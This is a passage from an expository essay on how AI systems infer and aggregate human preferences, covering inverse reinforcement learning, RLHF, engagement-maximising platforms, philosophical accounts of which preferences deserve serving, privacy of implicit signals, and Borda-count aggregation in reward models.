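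A partner's actions in a shared task fit the model better. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot that passes ingredients to a person making a pizza. The robot knows which toppings the pizza needs, but not how its partner likes to work, such as whether she wants the cheese on before the sauce or only one ingredient on the shared table at a time. The researchers assumed that the same preferences guide what she does and what she wants the robot to do, so each action she takes counts as a choice from everything she could have done at that moment. She can also press a button to approve or reject the robot's behaviour.

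In 100 simulated sessions of ten pizzas each, the average error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 when the robot learned from both actions and buttons, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. With 21 real people, who made three pizzas each, the errors were much larger (0.85, 0.91 and 1.01), and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The participants picked their preferences from the experimenter's list. The researchers analysed the data only after the sessions, so the robot never adapted to anyone during a session.

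In the simulations, assuming the wrong β usually increased the error, especially when the robot treated an erratic partner (β = 1) as a very reliable one (β = 10). The robot then probably interpreted her mistakes as preferences.

### Opposite preferences that predict the same behaviour

Misjudging the sign of β reverses the conclusion, while misjudging its size only makes the estimate less accurate. The reader opens the flood story 88% of the time, which fits a value of 1 and a β of 2. It also fits a value of −1 and a β of −2, which would mean that she tends to pick whatever is worse for her. The formula uses only the product of β and value, which is 2 in both cases, so the two explanations make the same prediction for every choice she faces. But the assistant should offer more flood stories if she likes them and fewer if she is drawn to what is bad for her.

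Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns that into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. The result holds even if the observer can already predict what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation doesn't help.

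When many theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and acts out a fixed pattern of behaviour.
- At every moment, she wants exactly what she is doing and never makes a mistake.
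- At every moment, what she is doing is the thing she least wants, and she always gets it wrong.

An explanation of a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Each absurd explanation is only a few lines longer than that program, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. This preference also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse, because reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

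These proofs assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation would be longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of each such effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture, unlike the rest. But the problem remains even if the conjecture is false, because a sensible explanation would still be about as long as its reverse.

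The reversed explanation can apply to an ordinary person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

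### Adding ordinary assumptions about people

Most of us assume that people usually prefer what they choose. This makes β positive, so the reader must value the flood story more than the museum story. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that inferring preferences requires assumptions of this kind, which they call normative assumptions. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about when someone is acting irrationally must already share some of these assumptions. The theorem shows only that the assumptions can't be derived from the behaviour itself. They could still be true, and whether they are accurate enough depends on the person and the task.

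One way to check these assumptions is to observe people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that used tasks with known goals to estimate β or people's mistaken beliefs about how a task works. Another study estimated people's driving skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. Candon and colleagues similarly estimated each participant's β from a practice pizza. However, a person who is careful with a pizza in a laboratory may be much less careful with her phone at midnight. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, conclusions drawn from behaviour can be very sensitive to errors in the assumed model of the person.

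Behaviour does identify values under certain mathematical conditions, but those conditions require outside knowledge. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one such condition, that the observer knows a way of acting whose expected reward is zero in every situation. She can then identify the rewards exactly. In the reader's case, the observer might need to know that a story picked at random is worth exactly nothing to the reader, which the log can't show.

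A fixed β is also a poor description of someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. A new user of a news app may open poor stories because she doesn't yet know which sections she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer such a learner's preferences. It proves that the observer's method has guarantees in some cases and that no guarantee is possible in others, depending on how the learner improves and which method the observer uses.

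Feedback also depends on what people believe about the system they are judging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A person who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car drives worse than she thinks, training it on her preference may send it off the cliff.

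One experiment used videos of a simulated self-driving car to test how people's beliefs affect the preferences they report. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

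A reward model that left out these beliefs would wrongly represent people who had seen the crash as caring less about speed. The participants gave explicit labels, but the same problem probably affects implicit feedback. A passenger who trusts a car may sit calmly through a manoeuvre that would alarm someone who doesn't.

Developers could also try to make people's answers fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game and asked them to compare short stretches of play. People who know the same rules can still disagree, because some add up the points in each stretch while others judge how good the decisions were. When the researchers displayed the relevant numbers or trained people to calculate them, the answers moved clearly towards the chosen method. Training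 people to judge decisions didn't carry over to a different game, perhaps because it tired them. Better agreement with the model also didn't always produce a better reward function, and the answers of people trained to add up points led to comparatively poor results.

This solution works only for explicit labels. If people learned to direct their gaze to suit a system, it would no longer be implicit feedback.

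### One user with two selves

Even the assumption that people usually prefer what they choose can be systematically wrong. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to the host of a party. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who refills it every time can make the guest worse off.

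Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, items are worth v on average, and after that they are worth nothing. Each item also costs W, the value of what she could be doing instead. The expected number of items in a session is

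T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected value of the session to the reflective self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The terms with q cover the items she sees before the reflective self wants to stop, and the terms with p cover the items the impulsive self adds afterwards. If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as a platform makes its content harder to put down.

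| p | Expected items per session | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no value. She quits if the platform goes past that setting, so a developer who tracks session length sees sessions lengthen steadily until she suddenly leaves.

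The platform could also lengthen sessions by offering content that interests the reflective self for longer. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.867, the average session again has 7.5 items, but it is worth 3.75 to the user. The developer therefore can't tell from average session length which kind of growth has occurred. Longer sessions are worth less to the user when the extra items come after the reflective self has lost interest, because she gives up W for each of those items and gets nothing from it.

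The two kinds of growth often occur together, since content that is hard to put down may also be better. If the average value of an item in this example rises with p as v = 1.5 + p, the user is best off at a p of about 0.55, where she sees 6.2 items and gets a value of 4.0. Sessions are longest at a p of about 0.87, where she sees almost twice as many items but gets no value from the session.

The model also makes a negative β more plausible. Once the reflective self has had enough, the next item is worth −1 and stopping is worth 0, but with a p of 0.7 the user still continues 70% of the time. If only the next item counts, fitting the choice model to this behavior gives a β of about −0.85. A user can therefore have a positive β early in the evening and a negative one an hour later, so a single assumption about all her choices will be wrong for part of the session.

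Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users, so the harm comes entirely from misreading their behaviour. They also make the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. In their model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a visit is better evidence of value than a long session, though it shows only that the user doesn't expect to be worse off for visiting.

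### Stating a preference or showing it

Because behaviour is hard to interpret, a developer might prefer to ask people what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. One agent, an instance of Claude Opus 4.5, received the 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Both then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The agents' decisions could determine a bonus payment, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

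The agent that had seen the person's past choices predicted 74% of new choices correctly, and the agent with the written instructions predicted 71% (p < 0.001). An agent that knew nothing about the person reached 65%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing how people choose in general. Two past choices from the more difficult pairs were enough to match the written instructions. Two easy choices, where almost everyone picks the same lottery, raised accuracy only to 68%.

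People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a person's choices, an agent given only those instructions reached 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. Ellis and Huang got similar results when they repeated the predictions with GPT-5.4, except that GPT-5.4's instructions did no better than people's own.

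Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, only 56% picked that agent when they had to decide which should act for them, a rate statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The past choices that Ellis and Huang call "revealed preferences" were not implicit feedback. The participants knew that an AI agent would learn from their choices, and each choice came with a complete list of options and their probabilities. A log of clicks contains neither the options nor the probabilities, so the result doesn't show that a developer can learn more from clicks than from asking.

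The experiment also counts a prediction as correct when it matches what the person went on to choose, whether or not the choice was good. This matters most for people whose choices break the standard rules of economics. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Dividing both chances of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair, and in standard theory this should not change the preference. Ellis and Huang found that the advantage of past choices over instructions grew with the number of such patterns a person showed, and was close to zero for people who showed none.

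They suggest that these people have more complex preferences, which are harder to describe. But some of the choices may be mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky argued with people about a problem of this kind, and some changed their minds about which answer was rational. An agent trained on such a person's earlier choices would keep choosing lotteries she no longer thinks she should take.

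## Which of a person's preferences deserve to be served

Even if a system overcame all these difficulties and correctly identified everything a person wants at one moment, it would still have to choose which wants to serve, because some of them conflict. Suppose a man tells his phone's assistant that he wants to quit gambling. The assistant receives his pulse from his watch, and it rises whenever a betting offer appears on the screen. The assistant has determined with certainty that the rise comes from a desire to bet, not fear of a relapse, and that his wish to quit is sincere. Should it show him the offers?

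The usual training methods don't settle which of a person's preferences an AI should serve. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a superficial taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, with some more abstract or longer-lasting than others, and finds it unclear which layer should have authority. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about which preferences should count, mostly in debates about what is good for a person.

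### Taking people's wants as they are

The simplest answer is to serve the preferences a person actually has, which developers largely do by default. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces their habit of using preferences in place of values to the economic theory of revealed preference.

The best argument for this answer is that it leaves people in charge of their own lives. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a preference-based form of utilitarianism, held that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. Anyone who overrules a person's wants for that person's own good claims to know better, and a company that claims this about its users may be mistaken or motivated by profit.

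But the gambler has two conflicting wants, so the assistant would have to compare their strength. Harsanyi thought that people show how much they want something by the risks they take for it. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5, although it is only 200 times as much money. Perhaps he badly needs the $1,000 for a deposit on a car. By this reasoning, the more recklessly a compulsive gambler bets, the more the prize matters to him. But he may be betting for the thrill, or because he finds it hard to stop.

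Actual preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment on this. Researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it back, while other students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. The gambler might likewise answer differently if an assistant asks whether he wants to place a bet tonight than if it asks whether he wants to give up tonight's bet, and there may be no neutral way to word the question.

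The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a more basic objection in a 2012 book that Infante and colleagues discuss. He argues that preferring something doesn't make it good for you, since people sometimes prefer an option because of a false belief and sometimes knowingly sacrifice their own interests. He concludes that well-being doesn't consist in satisfying preferences, even rational and well-informed ones. He treats preferences as evidence of well-being, and usually good evidence, because people tend to want what they reasonably expect to benefit them. But he lists addiction among the flaws that make this evidence unreliable, so the gambler's desire to bet is weak evidence that a bet would do him good.

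An opponent of paternalism can accept all of this and still object to interference, since a man may have a right to waste his own money. But the gambler chose to tell the assistant that he wants to quit. If it hides the offers, it overrules his want to gamble in favor of the want he stated, which is much less paternalistic than overruling him on a developer's authority.

### Correcting mistakes

Harsanyi didn't think every want deserved to be served as it stood. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences from his true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. With this distinction, a friend or an assistant can say someone is making a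 mistake while still judging by that person's own standards.

Learning the facts about probability would remove the gambler's reason to bet if he believes that a losing streak makes a win more likely, but it won't change much if he already knows the odds and enjoys the excitement. In that second case, Harsanyi's answer would depend on whether the excitement seriously interferes with the gambler's ability to choose rationally, which a pulse reading can't show.

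A better-informed version of a person may also want things that would be bad for the actual person. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) therefore asks what a fully informed and rational version of someone would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, a perfectly rational version of the gambler might enjoy a small bet now and then. But he would know that his actual self rarely stops at one, so he might want that self not to bet at all.

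In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati questioned whether such an adviser is possible. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, the adviser has to imagine, as well as understand intellectually, the various ways the person's life could go. Rosati doubted that one self could hold all the relevant perspectives. Someone who knows what it is like to be rich and bored can no longer see money the way a person who has never had any does. This is a serious problem for a theory of the best possible life, but it matters less for tonight's bet, because the gambler's adviser needs to know only a few likely outcomes.

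Rosati also asked why anyone should follow the advice of a self so different from their own. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports her argument that the theory can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be, because it identifies people with their current motivations, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu answers that personal ideals can count among a person's motivations. On that view, the gambler's idea of himself as a man who doesn't bet would help to shape the advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what a person's informed self can reasonably want for them depends on what it could reliably convey to them. By a similar standard, an assistant that predicted the gambler's ruin from other people's bank records shouldn't act on the prediction unless it could explain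 it to him.

Economists rely on corrected preferences when they recommend "nudges", which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any. In an example by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whichever food is displayed most prominently. The manager has to display something prominently, and Sunstein and Thaler want her to make customers better off by their own judgement. As Infante and colleagues interpret them, this means giving customers what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Economists call the attempt to work out what people would choose under these conditions preference purification.

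Infante and colleagues object that trying to find a person's preferences by removing their errors treats a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a faulty psychological shell, although psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. They imagine a customer called Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has perfect information, reasoning and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but logic alone doesn't determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If he can't settle the question by reasoning, he makes no mistake by taking whatever is at the front. Removing all of Joe's errors therefore wouldn't necessarily uncover a hidden preference that the manager could serve.

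The gambler is a difficult case for these critics. They concede that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, and a gambler who keeps relapsing is much like that drug user. The woman who lingers over alarming news is more like Joe. She may have no settled preference between reading about floods and reading about museums, so an assistant that claims to have found her true preference may have invented it.

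*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. A planner could then look for a consistent version of someone's preferences without assuming that a perfect reasoner inside the person already holds it. But there may be several consistent versions. The gambler would become consistent if he lost either his desire to bet or his desire to quit.

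### Wants that a person stands behind

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to choose between the two. People have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. In a 1971 essay, he described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and who wants to act on the desire to abstain. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he disowns. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to have it.

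Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea also suggests that assistants should serve people's endorsed preferences, meaning the desires they want to act on. Two people with identical reactions may therefore deserve different treatment. The gambler wants to act on his wish to quit, so the assistant should hide the betting offers. If another man's pulse rose in the same way but he was content to gamble, the assistant could show him the offers.

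Critics such as Gary Watson have asked what gives the second-order desire its authority, since it is only another desire. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, that desire's authority must come from a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by identifying wholeheartedly with a desire, much as someone who has checked a sum and has no doubts left can stop checking. But people can be wholehearted about ideals that others have forced on them. A gay man who grew up among people who condemned him may sincerely want not to desire men. An assistant that served this wish would be helping to harm him. The gambler's wish to quit could have a similar origin if, say, his parents taught him that buying even one lottery ticket was a sin.

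An assistant that knows a person's ideals can exploit them. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) defends AI advisers designed around what each person aspires to be. A critic had warned that such advisers could manipulate their users where power is unequal. Lang replies that his design, if followed, should rule out interference by third parties. But a bookmaker would have a financial incentive not to follow it. It could offer the gambler a "disciplined player" plan that appeals to his wish for self-control and keeps him betting.

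### Wanting little because little is available

Some wants are suspect because of how people came to have them. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox thinks they are sour because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him, even though he loses nothing if only his preferences matter. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. They form unintentionally and relieve the frustration of wanting something impossible.

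Not every adjustment to circumstances is of this kind. A farm labourer who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he has discovered what it offers, or because he has resigned himself to living there. Elster's main clue is whether the preference disappears when the labourer moves back, because resignation tends to wear off while the effects of learning last. The clue isn't conclusive, since addiction can also change preferences permanently. People may also deliberately train themselves to want less, usually by learning to appreciate what they have rather than by belittling what they can't get, as the fox does.

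Contentment is weak evidence that someone is well off. A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. One explanation, which Elster suggests, is that people let themselves want promotion once it becomes a real possibility. A system that interprets a lack of complaints as satisfaction could score best with users who have given up hope.

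The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described much graver cases from her work with women in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband and regarded the abuse as part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for lower pay than the men, with no chance of promotion, and didn't protest. Nussbaum argued that a just society can't treat such acceptance as a measure of what people are owed. She proposed a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and being safe from violence, whether or not they have learned to want them.

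However, discounting these women's wants may be disrespectful, because it treats the people with the fewest options as the worst judges of their own lives. Jayamma may know that her pay is unfair and have concluded that she would lose her job if she protested. In that case, her silence is a sensible strategy, and an outsider who dismisses it as a damaged preference has misunderstood her. It would be better to give people more options and let them decide. Elster considered letting people try different ways of life before they choose, although he feared this would leave them better informed but with less character.

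The gambler's preferences could adapt too. After six failed attempts to quit, he may tell the assistant that he never wanted to stop, though he has learned nothing new about gambling and has only lost hope. An assistant that served his actual preferences would bring back the betting offers at once. Elster's analysis is a reason to wait, but the assistant would insult the man by telling him he didn't mean what he said. It could mention a kind of help he hasn't tried and leave the decision to him.

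### What a good assistant would do

All these theories are about which preferences to serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't target preferences at all. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and often have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. A reward that gives every outcome a single number requires such a rate. That does little harm for grocery shopping, because most people can weigh quality against price. It is much less suitable for a choice between a career and a family, where neither option may be better overall.

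Preferences also change. When they change because a person has learned something, a system can aim at what he would want if he were better informed. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences formed in an addictive or oppressive environment are no better informed than the ones they replaced, so a system can't use this method to choose between them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, that means behaving as a good assistant would. Such an assistant admits that it may be wrong about what a person wants, and it doesn't pretend to know the best option in a hard choice. It understands that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already work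 partly this way. The people who compare chatbot answers for RLHF usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful, rather than which one they would personally enjoy.

A good assistant would hide betting offers from a gambler who wants to quit, because his wish to quit expresses something he values and his craving apparently doesn't. It would also let him change his mind. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences.

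Much then depends on who sets the standards, since a bookmaker's chatbot has the role of taking bets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people with bad values may agree on bad standards. They propose a fixed minimum instead, under which a system should be as competent as possible within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They treat honesty as a limit because a system judged only by results would learn that lies can be useful. They would forbid a system to exaggerate the gambler's losses, even if doing so helped him quit.

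Their minimum still allows an assistant to show the gambler an accurate advertisement for a legal bookmaker, because they measure competence by the user's goal and the gambler has two goals. The role-based view has a similar gap. An assistant can't give priority to a person's values until it knows which of that person's wants express them, and to know that it needs something like Harsanyi's or Frankfurt's theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, but they treat learning how to help in light of those preferences as a separate task.

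Jeremy Gillen criticized a different part of their paper. In an online exchange with Tan Zhi-Xuan, who posts as xuan, he disputed its claims about how an AI system's own preferences should be structured. He thought the other arguments he looked at were strong.

### Wants that a person never voiced

The gambler told the assistant that he wanted to quit, but it learned from his watch that he wanted to bet. An unspoken want can matter as much to someone's well-being as a spoken one. A patient who can't speak still wants the pain to stop, and a gambler who is too ashamed to ask for help may hope that somebody notices. A system that served only spoken wants would favour confident and articulate people and fail those who stopped asking because nobody listened.

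But speaking does more than reveal a want. When the gambler asks for help with quitting, he gives the assistant a task, and he can later cancel it or complain about the result. His pulse doesn't give the assistant a task. Wanting something is also different from consenting to it. People often want a second drink but turn it down, and a good host respects the refusal even if the desire is obvious. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication, but a craving isn't consent on either view. An unvoiced want may be a reason to offer someone something, but it isn't permission to go ahead. The gambler has said he wants to quit, so the assistant can't treat his pulse as a request for betting offers.

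A man whose heart beats faster when he sees betting odds may keep quiet about it on purpose, hoping that the desire to bet will pass. That wouldn't work if each passing desire changed what appeared on his screen. In *Concealment and Exposure* (1998), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that people can live together partly because they leave a great deal unsaid. Once someone says something openly, everyone involved has to respond to it. If the assistant mentions the man's faster heartbeat, he has to explain himself or pointedly say nothing. Better inference wouldn't solve this problem, because it arises even when the remark is kind and accurate.

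A theory based on preferences can give privacy some weight, because the wish to keep a want to oneself is also a preference, but a large enough benefit would outweigh that wish. A right to privacy is stronger, since it limits what others may do even when they could help. Ordinary judgements seem closer to the idea of a right. A friend who reads your diary to find out what you want for your birthday has wronged you, even if you love the present.

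Permission for one use of a signal also doesn't cover every other use. The man may have let his watch record his pulse to track his fitness, without agreeing that the assistant could look for cravings in the data or pass them on to advertisers. Hiding betting offers when his pulse showed he was most tempted would at least be close to what he had asked for, though the assistant should still have his permission. If it instead used his pulse to choose the best moment for an offer, it would be using information he never chose to give to work against a wish he had stated.

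Acting on a secret desire can also reveal it to other people. When an assistant notices that a subject upsets someone, it can often drop the subject without revealing anything. But if it starts offering things he has never mentioned, anyone who sees his screen may be able to guess what he wants.

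## The user's preferences against other people's

An assistant that correctly infers what its user wants can still harm other people affected by its choices. Its developer also has to train it on feedback from many people who want different things, and so decides, deliberately or not, whose preferences count.

### Who has a say at present

A very small number of annotators gave the first feedback that shaped chatbots. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) report in *Personalisation within bounds* that developers typically relied on fewer than 100 crowdworkers, most of them in the United States. Five contractors supplied half the data for one question-answering system, and about 20 people supplied 80% of another dataset. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

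Developers have a say through their guidelines for annotators. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, the training then merged all three into a single reward.

Learning from users' reactions, such as the hearts on Meta's chatbot, brings in far more people but doesn't give them equal influence. Someone who leaves ten hearts a day contributes much more to the training than someone who never leaves any.

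Businesses that build products on a model also have a say. A travel company can tell its booking assistant to discuss only travel, even when customers want to discuss other things. People who never use the system usually have no say, even if it writes the emails they receive.

### How training combines conflicting preferences

A reward model normally gives each answer a single score for everyone. If people disagree, the training has to combine their preferences, and most developers never choose a rule for this. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores an answer by how often people prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

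Suppose 51% of people rank answer A first, B second and C third, while the other 49% rank B first, C second and A third. The table shows the share of people who prefer each answer to each of the others. Adding up each answer's shares gives the same ranking as averaging them.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
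| C | 0.49 | 0 | – | 0.49 |

B wins easily, so a chatbot that maximises the learned reward gives everyone B, even though a majority puts A first. If we fit these shares with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, the scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. With those scores, the reward model predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do. The model gives each answer only one score, so B's unanimous win over C also raises its predicted share against A.

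B may well be a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last and almost half the population ranks A last. But if the data didn't include C, which nobody ranks first, A would win by 51 to 49. A developer can therefore change the winner by adding a mediocre answer to the comparisons.

The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If everyone in the majority pretended to like B least, the sums would be 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, and the majority would get its way. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could misreport their preferences like this. Users could try something similar with implicit feedback, since some already swipe past videos on purpose to steer their feeds.

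Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant inconveniences each richer user by one point and benefits each poorer user by 20. If 80% of users are richer, mentioning it benefits users by 3.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

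More data won't solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always use such comparisons alone to rank answers by their average value to people. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences is dangerous too, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something terrible.

They propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, which at least shows where people disagree. They tested this on a public dataset in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. The test used "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Using the new model and scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness dropped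 only from 68% to 66%.

This pessimistic scoring is also a choice about whose preferences count, because it favours whoever likes an answer least. That makes sense when the answer would explain how to build a weapon. With the Pell Grant, it could hurt the poorer students again if the richer ones disliked the information enough.

### What people say they want

Some of these conflicts would matter less if people broadly agreed about how AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examines 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey in which English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries wrote a few sentences on how they would instruct an AI language model to behave.

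Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23%. The people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by experts, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness was suppressing. A chatbot can't fully satisfy all of them with the same answer about vaccines.

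On other matters, people disagreed. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, such as refusals and warnings, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Many requests also came with conditions that people can't express by choosing between two answers, for example that the AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to.

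Only 12% of the survey's respondents asked for customisation, and some of them wanted the AI to behave differently for work than for storytelling, not to adapt to them personally. About 1% said they didn't want it to adapt to users. The answers averaged 40 words and probably contain whatever came to mind first, so these figures don't show that most people are indifferent to personalisation. The categories are also rough, since two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately. The survey has few respondents from Africa and South America.

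People's choices can also differ from their stated preferences. The researchers checked 50 of the respondents' conversations with chatbots and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Learning from those choices would move a system away from truthfulness, which people request most often.

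### The case for personalisation

With personalisation, the 51% in the earlier example would get A and the 49% would get B, so everyone would have their first choice. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that aggregation serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the trained chatbot will be too blunt for the 40%.

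Most people are probably in the minority about something. Suppose 60% of users side with the majority on directness, 60% on length and 60% on formality, and that these tastes are unrelated. Only about 22% would then side with the majority on all three, so a chatbot that always followed the majority would disappoint the other 78% on at least one.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe the change in one line of mathematics. An ordinary language model estimates

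P(next word | words so far),

and a personalised one estimates

P(next word | words so far, user).

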